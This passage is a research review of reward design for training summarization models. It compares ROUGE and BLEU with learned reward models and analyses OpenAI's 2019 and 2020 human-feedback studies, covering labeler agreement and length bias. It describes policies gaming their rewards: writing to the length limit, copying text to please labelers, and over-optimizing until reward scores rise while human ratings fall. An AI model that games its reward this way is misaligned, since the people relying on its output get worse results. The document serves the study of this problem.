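| Chang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 36.3 | 31.6 | 37.3 |
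| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 26.7 | 23.8 | 28.8 |

BLEU came close to the reward model in the first study and fell well behind it in the second. Poor references do not explain the second result, since GPT-4o-mini wrote them all. The choice of training examples may matter. Chang and colleagues trained on the 5,000 prompts where the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores, and found this worked better than choosing prompts at random. Jiang and colleagues trained on 10,000 random prompts.

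Chang and colleagues also had two of their coauthors compare 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so 50% would not mean the models were equal. The second annotator preferred the reward model's answer outright in the remaining 47.5% of cases. The two annotators also agreed only moderately, so the trial does not show which model was better.

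These results narrow the case against overlap rewards by showing that BLEU can be a useful training target when a strong model supplies the references, which was not an option in 2019. Human judgment still plays a part, because slightly over half of the references in Chang and colleagues' main experiments came from language models such as ChatGPT, which had itself learned from human feedback.

Jiang and colleagues improved on both BLEU and the reward model by measuring overlap with keywords from each reference. A language model picks keywords that cover the reference's main points, about 15% of its text. The reward measures how well the answer matches those keywords in order, using the longest common subsequence as ROUGE-L does. Short programs also check style features such as length and formatting. This reward scored 39.8 with the larger model and 31.1 with the smaller one, ahead of every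 method in the table. Much of BLEU's weakness may therefore come from giving credit for unimportant words.

### When a learned reward does worse than ROUGE

A learned reward is not necessarily better than ROUGE. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained the same 3-billion-parameter model to write long answers using three different rewards: ROUGE-L, a general reward model trained on 80,000 preference examples, and PrefBERT. PrefBERT is a small model trained on 19,000 rated answers to predict how good an answer is compared with a reference. Four of the authors then rated answers to 150 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, without seeing which model had written them.

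| Reward | Rated 4 or 5 by people | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| PrefBERT | 51.0% | 258 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.7% | 182 |
| None (starting model) | 37.8% | 194 |
| General reward model | 31.7% | 710 |

The general reward model scored longer answers so much higher that the policy soon wrote answers as long as the limit allowed. An AI judge still gave this policy the highest average score of all the trained models, but people rated it below the model it started from. This is a reason to be cautious about instruction-following benchmark scores, which also depend on AI judges.

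PrefBERT's advantage over ROUGE-L supports learning rewards from human judgments, but the size of that advantage is unclear. The reported average ratings are almost tied, at 3.36 for PrefBERT and 3.31 for ROUGE-L. PrefBERT's average cannot be right, however, because its ratings on the three datasets in the test were all higher, at 3.5, 3.55 and 3.6. PrefBERT also uses a reference answer, so its success does not show that a learned reward can work without one.

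Stiennon and colleagues limited the length problem by capping summaries at 48 tokens and training their reward on comparisons of the same kind of summary. The advantage they found for this reward over ROUGE may not extend to a general reward model on a task without a tight length limit.

### ROUGE rewards in recent summarization

Researchers still train summarizers on ROUGE. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained a model with half a billion parameters to summarize several news articles at once. It scored 41.4 on ROUGE-1 when the reward was ROUGE and 33.1 when the reward came from a model trained on human preferences. These scores are weak evidence of which summaries people would prefer, because ROUGE was both the training target and the test. The ROUGE-trained model also scored higher on a reference-free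 measure of how well the summary's topics matched those of the articles, but human raters did not compare the two sets of summaries.

Another result from the same study shows that ROUGE can still mislead. On a dataset of scientific papers, supervised training raised ROUGE-1 from 25.1 to 33.6. But GPT-4.1, comparing summaries for 100 examples, chose the untrained model's 71 times with one ordering of the pair and 89 times with the other. An AI judge is not a substitute for human raters, but its disagreement with ROUGE resembles the one in Böhm and colleagues' extractive trial.

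Li and colleagues got their best results on the news articles by combining ROUGE with a reward for covering the articles' topics. GPT-4.1 chose the resulting model's summaries over the supervised model's in 78 of 100 cases, and in 71 when the order of the summaries was reversed. ROUGE may therefore be more useful as part of a reward than as the whole reward.

*LexLattice* (Rittikar and Ramanna, 2026) used ROUGE to train an extractive summarizer for European Union laws. ROUGE suits this task as a reward because a system that copies whole paragraphs cannot learn to write broken sentences, and because exact wording matters more in law than in a Reddit post. Even so, reinforcement learning added little after the system had learned to imitate high-ROUGE selections. ROUGE-1 rose from 54.8 to 55.0 in English and fell from 58.8 to 58.6 in French, although ROUGE-L improved in both languages. Like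 Böhm and colleagues' abstractive system, the summarizer uses the length of the reference to decide when to stop.

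## What labelers rewarded: copying in 2019 and the new procedure of 2020

The comparisons of ROUGE with learned rewards treat human judgments as the standard. The researchers in OpenAI's 2019 study came to doubt that standard. Their labelers strongly preferred summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the policy learned to copy. For the 2020 study, OpenAI changed how it hired, trained and supervised labelers.

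### The 2019 results

Ziegler and colleagues compared systems in pairs, using 1,024 posts or articles for each pair. Three labelers picked the better summary, following the same instructions as in training, and the majority vote decided. The table shows how often labelers preferred the main policy, which started from GPT-2 and trained on 60,000 labels.

| Main policy compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
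|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised model, then trained on 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

The policy's wins over the reference summaries worried the researchers. Lead-3 beat the references by even more, with labelers preferring it on 97% of posts and 89% of articles. Labelers also judged the policy slightly worse than lead-3.

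Random choice of articles adds an error of only about 1.6 percentage points, but results varied much more between training runs. On Reddit, the policy trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons with one trained on 30,000, and on news it won 47% against one trained on 15,000. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the benefit of collecting labels during training. For Reddit, labelers preferred the online policy to the offline one 71% of the time according to the introduction, but 64% according to the results table.

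Labelers preferred the main policy to the other two trained systems, but ROUGE ranked it last. On news, the policy that started from the supervised model had a ROUGE-1 score of 40.1, the supervised model 39.5 and the main policy 37.4. The order was the same on Reddit. Böhm and colleagues had taken a similar disagreement as evidence against ROUGE, but here the researchers had reason to distrust the labelers too.

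### What the policy copied

To find out why labelers liked the main policy so much, Ziegler and colleagues measured how many of its sentences came word for word from the source. They also read each system's summaries of 30 posts and 30 articles and counted those that made only statements the source supported.

| Summaries | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
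|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised model, then 60,000 labels | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Main policy | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Reference summaries | 1% | 3% | not judged | not judged |

The main policy had become almost entirely extractive, although nothing in its design favored copying. Copying also made it far more accurate than the supervised model. Even with only 30 summaries per dataset, the gap on Reddit is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 70% to 95% for the main policy and 14% to 44% for the supervised model.

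The policy that started from the supervised model copied much less and made many more errors. Both it and the supervised model paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together. For example, one Reddit user envied the singer Emma Blackery's ability and could not explain why her music was so moving. In the supervised model's summary, the user was jealous of her music and had no idea why.

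The main policy's summary of the same post skipped an opening remark about a YouTube comment and copied the next few sentences, which was typical. The policy began its summary with the source's first three words for 28.3% of Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "okay". For news articles, the rate was 77.6% overall but 1.4% when the first three words included a colon, which usually marks a label such as "Winner:".

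Ziegler and colleagues therefore called the policy a "smart copier", but they could not show that it had learned from the labels to skip these openings. GPT-2 also skipped them before any training on labels, so the policy may have learned from the reward only to copy more.

Copying does not guarantee accuracy. In one post, a Reddit user argued that nobody yet knew why a voting machine's count differed from the reported one, and gave the example of a hypothetical machine that had processed 120 votes. The policy copied the example but left out the "E.g." in front of it, so the summary presented a hypothetical case as fact and missed the user's point.

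### Two explanations

One explanation is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to choose summaries that were useful, made sense on their own and accurately stated the important points, and to mark down any that added information. For news, they also had to mark down quotations that did not match the article word for word. Nothing in the instructions discouraged copying. Before it was trained on the labelers' choices, GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence, and those sentences were accurate while much of its other text was not. Labelers favored the accurate summaries, so training made copying more likely.

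This explains why labelers preferred the main policy to the three systems that often made false statements, but not why they preferred it to the reference summaries. The researchers wrote in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the study, that they disagreed with the labelers and found the references accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

They therefore proposed a second explanation, that some labelers used copying as a shortcut. Spotting a copied sentence is much quicker than checking a paraphrase, which requires understanding the source. OpenAI described the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it." A labeler who followed this rule would reject most references, however good, because they almost never copied a whole sentence.

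The shortcut could also explain why lead-3 beat the main policy on Reddit, since lead-3 copies every sentence and the policy copied 71%. It is a weaker explanation for the news results, where the policy copied 98% of its sentences and still lost 60% of the comparisons. News stories put the main facts first, so labelers may have found the opening sentences more informative than the policy's selection.

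The researchers inferred the shortcut from the labelers' choices without observing anyone use it. Some of those choices have simpler explanations. A careful reader could easily prefer a few copied sentences to the reference for the Emma Blackery post, which was "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Many references were also much shorter than the policy's summaries, and Ziegler and colleagues did not adjust for length.

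### A second look at the news references

The 2020 study helps check the shortcut explanation, because its labelers were supervised more closely and also compared lead-3 with the news references. They still preferred lead-3, rating it 6.23 out of 7 on average, against 5.54 for the references. Lead-3 was about 50% longer, but after Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length with a regression, it still scored slightly higher, at 5.68.

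The researchers then looked at a sample of 143 comparisons. In 20 of them, labelers had rated lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references omitted a key point, often because the editors had written the highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article. One article reported that a Dutch company had hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. Its reference described what the robots were made of and who created them, but did not mention the company or the event.

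Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable and that treating these highlights as reference summaries could be a mistake. This weakens the 2019 researchers' claim that the references were better, at least for news. Some of the 2019 labelers' preference for copied news sentences was probably justified.

On Reddit, the two groups of labelers disagreed much more. The 2019 labelers preferred lead-3 to the references on 97% of posts, while simple extractive summaries did poorly in 2020. In three examples from the 2020 paper, the first two sentences of a post scored 7 out of 7 for accuracy but only 3, 1 and 2 for overall quality. The references scored 6, 6 and 7 overall. The comparison is inexact because the studies used different numbers of sentences and the 2020 references had been filtered. Still, the contrast is large, and the case that the 2019 labelers took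 a shortcut is much stronger for Reddit than for news.

### A reward that matched the wrong judgments

The reward model and PPO apparently worked as intended, and the copying problem lay in the labelers' judgments. Labelers strongly preferred the copying policy to the references and to all three systems that copied much less, and they preferred lead-3, which copied even more, to the policy. OpenAI summarized the result as a success in matching the labelers' preferences, though those preferences did not always match the researchers' own.

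Fitting the same labels more closely would not have fixed this problem. The human evaluation could not detect it because the evaluation used the same pool of labelers and the same instructions as training. Ziegler and colleagues warned that high scores in such a test show only that the policy satisfies its labelers. They noticed the problem because they read the summaries themselves and because the wins over the references were implausibly large.

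Quality control could also miss a preference for copying. Scale AI, which supplied the labelers, first taught the task to a small trusted group, using the instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labeled. When several of these trusted labelers agreed on a new comparison, Scale used it to test freelance workers and removed those who did badly. If the trusted labelers favored copying too, a freelancer who took the same shortcut could pass. Scale sometimes also checked answers against the researchers' own labels, but only a small number of them.

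The policy learned from new labels as it trained, so workers had to return answers within about 30 minutes, which made their work harder to check. The test questions used GPT-2's original summaries, so they looked less like the real questions as the policy changed, and workers could have told which questions were tests.

### How often people agreed in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues later measured label quality by having two of the researchers each answer 100 questions per task that five labelers had already answered. Everyone chose the best of four texts, so random choices would agree 25% of the time.

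| People compared | Reddit summaries | Cheerful text |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 62% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% | 44% |
| Two labelers | 46% | 38% |

The main text instead gives 46% and 38% as the rates between researchers and labelers. These match the table's figures for two labelers, so the text probably quotes the wrong row.

On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, which suggests that they shared a standard the researchers did not. Careless answers alone would not explain this gap, because they would lower both rates. On the cheerful-text task, where copying offered no advantage, labelers agreed more often with the researchers than with each other. The evidence is weak, however, because the 8-point gap on Reddit is only about 1.5 times its standard error. All the questions also used GPT-2's original summaries, which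 rarely copied whole sentences, so labelers had little chance to use the shortcut.

### The procedure of 2020

According to OpenAI's 2020 announcement of the second study, the earlier labelers had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average. This time, the researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then discussed disagreements with a few early labelers before writing instructions for a larger group. They then hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, one of which was again Scale.

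OpenAI paid the contractors by the hour, which reduced the incentive to rush. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

For each comparison, labelers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. It also made the copying shortcut harder to use, because labelers could not check for copied sentences without the post. They then read the post and marked their choice on the nine-point confidence scale.

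The instructions also changed, listing six qualities roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, purpose, brevity and style. A good paraphrase should now rank above a copied sentence that was true but missed the point.

About 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labelers and show them where they disagreed. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room, and some had video calls with the researchers. The researchers also labeled some comparisons themselves to check agreement, and they dismissed the labelers who did worst. They included comparisons between supervised summaries and references in most batches to detect gradual changes in standards, and the share of labelers preferring each kind stayed roughly constant.

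Stiennon and colleagues designed this procedure to reproduce their own judgment. They defined a good summary by their own standards and hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. High agreement between labelers and researchers therefore shows that the labelers had learned those standards, but other readers might want something different from a summary. The researchers considered their own judgment an acceptable standard for summaries, but probably not for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. For those tasks, they recommended involving the people the model would affect.

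### Comparing agreement across the two studies

On summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Given the margins of error, this difference may be due to chance. Across all the training comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time on average.

These rates are much higher than the 38% from 2019, partly because the 2020 labelers chose between two summaries instead of four. Random answers agree 50% of the time with two options and 25% with four. Even equally careful people are more likely to disagree when they choose the best of four.

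The softmax formula from reward modeling can illustrate how agreement between labelers depends on the question they are asked. Suppose two people value four summaries at 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each chooses with the probabilities the formula gives. They will pick the same best summary 48% of the time. If they instead compare the same summaries two at a time, they will agree on 72% of the pairs.

Adjusting the spacing of the values to match each 2019 rate gives a rough equivalent for pairs.

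| People compared | Best of four, 2019 | Rough equivalent for pairs | Better of two, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 80% | 73% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% | 64% | 77% |
| Two labelers | 46% | 70% | 69% |

On this estimate, labelers agreed with each other about as often in both studies but agreed with the researchers considerably more in 2020, as one would expect if the training changed the labelers' standards more than their consistency. But the estimate is crude. It also implies that the researchers became less consistent, though the 2020 summaries may just have been closer in quality. Stiennon and colleagues also left out comparisons where either person had no preference, which probably raised their agreement rates.

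It is safer to compare only the order of the rates within each study. In 2019, labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, and in 2020 the order was reversed. The 2020 gap is about three times its standard error, so it is much less likely than the 2019 gap to be due to chance.

The 2020 labelers also showed little sign of favoring copying for its own sake, and the researchers shared whatever preference remained. When comparing summaries from the same model, the labelers chose the one with more copied text 58% of the time, and the researchers chose it 62% of the time.

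### What else changed in 2020

The 2020 policies did not become copiers. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by the share of a summary's word pairs that appear in the same order in the source, with gaps allowed. On Reddit, training on the reward lowered this share from 48.9% to 46.0% for the larger model and raised it from 49.0% to 53.3% for the smaller one. The changes on news were also modest and in the same directions. Labelers preferred these policies' summaries to the Reddit references, and this time the researchers largely agreed.

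Better labeling may have contributed to this, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show how much. The 2020 models were larger, and a larger model can paraphrase more accurately, which removes one of the main advantages of copying. The researchers also removed many poor references from the Reddit data, separated the policy from the value function and stopped collecting labels during training.

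The starting point alone could account for much of the drop in copying. The 2020 policies started from supervised summarizers. When Ziegler and colleagues started from a supervised summarizer in 2019, with the old labeling procedure, the policy copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit, compared with 71% for the policy that started from GPT-2. This is partly because the KL penalty kept the policy close to a supervised model that rarely copied whole sentences.

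Separating these causes would require training the 2020 models on labels collected under the 2019 procedure, which neither study did. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out labelers who agreed less often with the others, but this did not improve the reward model. That result is weak evidence about the 2019 labels, because all the 2020 labelers had already passed the training.

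## Human preference for the 2020 models over supervised models and human-written summaries

In the main trial of their 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers compare each model's summary of a Reddit post with the one the post's author had written, using validation posts that the models had not trained on. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred its summary. A model that imitated the human-written summaries perfectly would score 50%, because labelers could not tell the two apart.

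People preferred the supervised models' summaries to the human-written ones less than half the time. The rate was 43% for the largest supervised model, which had about 12 billion parameters. It was 61% for the model trained on human feedback with 1.3 billion parameters, and about 70% for the one with 6.7 billion.

These scores also allow a rough estimate of how the models would do against each other. In the Bradley-Terry model, the small feedback policy's 61% against the references corresponds to log odds of 0.45, and the large supervised model's 43% to −0.28. Given the difference of 0.73, labelers would choose the small feedback policy over the large supervised model about 67% of the time. They would choose the larger feedback policy over the same supervised model about 76% of the time. OpenAI argued that training on feedback was therefore a cheaper way to get good summaries than building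 a bigger supervised model, although the labelers' time and the repeated training runs offset some of the saving.

### Adjusting for length

Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the feedback policies ended up writing close to the longest summaries allowed, 48 tokens. Part of their lead could therefore come from length alone. To estimate how much, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices, using only which policy wrote each summary and how long the two summaries were:

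$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = s_A - s_B + c \log\frac{\text{length}_A}{\text{length}_B}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ measure how much labelers like the two policies, and *c* measures how much they like length. When the lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero and the last term disappears. The regression then estimates how often labelers would choose policy *A* if both policies wrote summaries of the same length.

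Controlling for length lowered the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries over the references from 70% to 65%. In log odds, the lead fell from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounts for about a quarter of it. Length also accounts for about a third of the policy's lead over supervised training.

The regression assumes that doubling a summary's length has the same effect regardless of its source. Stiennon and colleagues also grouped the summaries by length, a check that does not need this assumption, and found that the feedback policy did better than the supervised model at every length.

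Whether to adjust for length is debatable. A longer summary may win because it includes a point that the shorter one leaves out, and the regression attributes that advantage to length. The adjusted figure may therefore understate the improvement for readers who want more detail, while the unadjusted figure overstates it for readers who want brevity.

### Coverage, accuracy and coherence

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence, and overall quality. Coverage is how much of the post's important information the summary includes, accuracy is whether the post supports the summary's statements, and coherence is how easy the summary is to read on its own.

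The feedback policies beat the supervised models on all four measures of quality, with the largest margin on coverage. This fits the finding about length, since a summary near the 48-token limit can include more of the post.

The larger feedback policy received a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written references. The supervised model nearly matched the references it imitated, but their quality was low. OpenAI noted that some of the feedback policy's summaries were also inaccurate.

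### News articles

Stiennon and colleagues then had the same policies summarize CNN/Daily Mail articles, which are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written very differently. The policies had seen news in pretraining, but not in supervised fine-tuning, the human comparisons or reinforcement learning. Labelers rated each summary from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between two, because the policies' summaries were much shorter than the other summaries.

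| Summaries | Average length in characters | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
| Feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion parameters | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a Google model fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |

Training with human feedback on summaries of Reddit posts improved news summaries by 0.84 points over supervised training on the same posts. The resulting policy scored nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on reference summaries of news articles. The reward model had evidently learned something about summaries in general.

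OpenAI also said that, with length controlled, labelers rated the feedback policy's summaries above the news references. This result depends on how one adjusts for length. Among the policy's summaries, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rating about 0.9 points higher. Extending that trend to the references' average length of 314 characters would give the policy about 6.5, but its summaries were rarely close to that long, so this estimate is a long extrapolation. Among the references, an extra 100 characters was associated with a difference of only about 0.1 points, so adjusting them to the policy's length would lower their rating to about 5.4, still above the policy's 5.25.

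Lead-3 beat every model, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked whether this meant the models were ineffective on news or the dataset was unfit for serious research. The faults Stiennon and colleagues found in the news references partly support the second explanation, but they cannot explain why lead-3 also beat the feedback policy. Lead-3 probably benefited from its length and from the fact that news stories usually put their main facts first.

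### What a win over a weak reference proves

OpenAI said that its policies probably did not summarize as well as people can, because neither dataset's reference summaries were of the highest quality. For example, a Reddit user who adds a TL;DR line may be joking or in a hurry, and nobody checks the result.

Later evaluations of news summaries found the same weakness in the standard references. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rate summaries of 100 articles from CNN/Daily Mail and 100 from XSum, a collection of BBC stories. The workers judged 84% of the CNN/Daily Mail references and 37% of the XSum references to be faithful to the article. XSum's creators used each story's opening sentence as the reference and removed it from the article, so the reference often contains facts missing from the remaining text.

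One CNN/Daily Mail article is about a £140,000 Hermes handbag. Its reference summary begins by calling the bag a "rare tote" and does not mention Hermes until the last sentence, which says two celebrities are fans of the brand. The editors' bullet points do not make a coherent paragraph when joined together.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can outperform the references it learned from. Pegasus and BRIO, both fine-tuned on the CNN/Daily Mail references, scored 3.93 and 3.94 out of 5 for coherence, while the references scored 3.20. This is probably because the faults vary from one reference to the next, so a model that learns the most common patterns avoids many of them. A model can therefore beat weak references without human feedback, although the supervised models in OpenAI's Reddit trial did not beat theirs.

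Weak references can also make a model's summaries worse. When Zhang and colleagues prompted Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, to summarize XSum articles, 97% of its summaries were faithful. After they added five reference summaries to the prompt as examples, the figure fell to 77%.

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared the same OpenAI model with BRIO and with T0, a model fine-tuned on many tasks. The study used 100 CNN articles from 2022, too recent to be in the older datasets, and had three people choose the best summary of each. By majority vote, the OpenAI model won on 58% of the articles, BRIO on 36% and T0 on 8%, with a tie counted as a win for each tied model. On older CNN articles with references, the OpenAI model scored almost 7 ROUGE-L points below BRIO. Learning to match the references had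 raised BRIO's ROUGE score but had not produced the summaries people liked best.

Goyal and colleagues thought a system fine-tuned on a large set of high-quality summaries might beat the OpenAI model, and they did not conclude that imitation is a poor way to train. In the Reddit trial, the supervised models learned from casual TL;DR lines, while the feedback policies also learned from thousands of hours of careful work by trained labelers. The gap between 43% and 61% thus reflects both a different training method and much better data.

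### The missing demonstrations

To separate the two, Stiennon and colleagues would have had to pay the same labelers to spend about as many hours writing summaries as they had spent comparing them, then train a supervised model on those summaries. They said this was too expensive. They also argued that comparisons would be more practical for tasks where writing a good answer takes great skill or a lot of time.

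Many of the same researchers ran a version of this experiment in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021). They trained models to summarize novels by summarizing short passages, then summarizing the summaries. For passages near the start of each book, one group of labelers both wrote summaries and compared the models' summaries. The researchers asked labelers to judge each summary's quality given its length, partly so that the models would not gain by always writing as much as possible.

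The researchers trained supervised models with about 6 billion parameters on different numbers of written summaries. They then further trained the models that had been trained on fewer summaries, using reinforcement learning on a roughly equal number of comparisons.

| Written summaries | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | About as good as 10,000 written summaries |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | Clearly better than 20,000 written summaries |

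Making a comparison took about a third as long as writing a summary, so the mixed training sets took about two thirds as much labeling time as the sets of written summaries they were tested against. More written summaries brought diminishing returns, so comparisons became more valuable once the model was fairly good.

This is good evidence that the advantage of feedback does not come only from replacing bad references. It does not show how large the advantage would have been on Reddit, because Wu and colleagues tested fiction and used different models. The evidence also supports using comparisons in addition to written summaries, not instead of them, since every feedback policy in the experiment started from a supervised model.

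Zhang and colleagues suggest that one reason comparisons might help is that people do not always write the kind of summary they prefer to read. One of their paid writers, who paraphrased heavily, later judged pairs of summaries and chose Instruct Davinci's over the human writers' 57% of the time, although the model copied much more from the articles. A reward model can learn such preferences from people's choices, but supervised training has only the summaries they write.

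### Other systems, other posts and other judges

A second NeurIPS reviewer complained that the trial included too few outside systems and named PEGASUS, then one of the leading summarizers. Stiennon and colleagues replied that PEGASUS had only about 500 million parameters and that, in its developers' own evaluation, people rated its summaries of posts from the Reddit forum r/tifu below the references. The feedback policies beat the references on a dataset that included posts from the same forum. The researchers thought a comparison with much smaller models would be uninformative because it would mix the effects of size and feedback. That is a fair reason to use the supervised models as the main baseline, but it leaves open how the policies would have ranked among the best summarizers of 2020. T5's higher rating on news suggests that they would not always have come first.

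Another reviewer wanted a comparison with the 2019 policy of Ziegler and colleagues, the closest earlier work. The published paper describes how the method changed but does not compare the two policies directly, so it does not show how much the changes improved the summaries.

Posts from r/relationships dominated the training data, which also limits the result. The next largest forum, r/AskReddit, supplied only 13% of the posts, so a policy could do well by learning to state who is involved, what went wrong and what advice the writer wants. The news results are the best evidence against this objection, since a policy that had learned only this pattern would have done poorly on a report about robots or a boxing match. But a third reviewer concluded from the same results that a summarizer still needs training on the kind of text it will be used for.

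The feedback policies also had an advantage because their reward model was trained on comparisons by the same pool of labelers who judged the summaries. The supervised models and the Reddit users couldn't learn what these labelers preferred, and other readers might have liked the feedback policies' summaries less.

Readers can differ a lot in which summaries they prefer. Goyal and colleagues asked untrained participants which summaries they would want to see while browsing the web, without defining quality. All three chose the OpenAI model's summary on fewer than 30% of the articles, and at least one person chose BRIO's on more than 60%. An average preference can still be clear when individuals disagree this much, but a trial with trained labelers will tend to hide the disagreement.

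### Comparisons with better human summaries

To replace the weak references, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers and paid them $4 per article for summaries of about 50 words, which took 12 to 15 minutes each. Crowd workers rated these summaries in the same way as the earlier ones. The figures combine articles from both news datasets.

| Summaries | Faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
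|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Original references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |

Instruct Davinci appears far better than people when compared with the original references, but it was about equal to writers who had 15 minutes and a reason to take care. When six annotators compared 100 pairs of summaries of nearly the same length, they preferred the model and the writers equally often overall, but they hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was only 0.07. Zhang and colleagues did not know exactly how OpenAI had trained the model, and they listed human feedback as just one possible reason for its success.

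In 2021, people still wrote much better summaries of whole books than models did. Wu and colleagues paid two labelers to read each of 40 popular new books and write a summary. The best model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on human feedback, the same general method that had beaten Reddit users' summaries on an easier task. On average, labelers rated its summaries much lower than the human ones, and just over 5% of the model's summaries scored 6 out of 7.

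Recent studies disagree about whether models have since caught up. In *References Matter* (2025), three graduate students in computational linguistics judged summaries of 48 documents from several genres. Each document had four summaries written by language models and five by people, and the students usually rated the models' summaries higher. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) treats model-written summaries as good enough to replace the original news references when scoring other systems.

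Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026). They compared human references with summaries by five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The 1,820 documents included Chinese novels, scientific papers, recorded talks, European Union laws and sets of news articles about the same event. People ranked the human summary above a given model's between 66% and 90% of the time. They found the human summaries more informative and faithful, but GPT's and Claude's more coherent.

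Liu and colleagues then had 81 people write new summaries, with up to two hours for each. On all five datasets, the new summaries had a larger lead over the models in informativeness and faithfulness than the original references did. For the sets of news articles, the lead in informativeness over the average model grew from 0.38 to 0.44 points on a five-point scale. With only 24 new summaries per dataset, an increase that small could be due to chance, but the lead itself did not depend on the original references.

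Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favored models because judges who give a single overall verdict are swayed by fluent writing. This cannot be the whole explanation, because their own win rates also come from overall rankings. The length and difficulty of the documents probably matter more. Summarizing a novel or several overlapping reports requires many more decisions about what to include than summarizing a short news story, where a careful writer has little room to improve on a competent summary.

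Agreement may also depend on how judges are selected. Liu and colleagues accepted only the 167 of 787 applicants whose ratings closely followed those of experts, and later excluded anyone whose ratings drifted too far from the group's. Agreement on each quality was at least 0.70, ten times the figure for overall preference in Zhang and colleagues' trial. As with OpenAI's labelers, part of this consistency comes from choosing people who share a standard.

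## Over-optimization: when a higher reward meant a worse summary

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it can overrate some summaries. A policy can therefore raise its score either by writing better summaries or by writing ones that the reward model overrates. In over-optimization, the score keeps rising while people like the summaries less and less. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced this effect to learn how far they could trust their reward.

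### Weakening the penalty

Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train a range of policies against a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, from the third of their four generations of reward models. Each policy had a different KL penalty. A weaker penalty let the policy move farther from the supervised model and reach a higher score from the reward model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

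The reward model's scores also predict the results of those comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a summary that scores one point above the reference should win 73% of the time, and one that scores three points above should win 95% of the time. The researchers could therefore compare each policy's predicted win rate with its actual one.

Light optimization improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened further, the actual win rate fell behind the predicted rate and then dropped, while the predicted rate kept rising. Among heavily optimized policies, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

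The most extreme policy with published summaries had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the supervised model. In a 48-token summary, this means that each token was on average about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model. The study's final policies diverged by 14 nats (6.7 billion parameters) and 18 nats (1.3 billion), which makes each token about 1.3 and 1.5 times as likely on average. Best-of-N sampling could never get near 250 nats, because it would need about $10^{109}$ samples per post.

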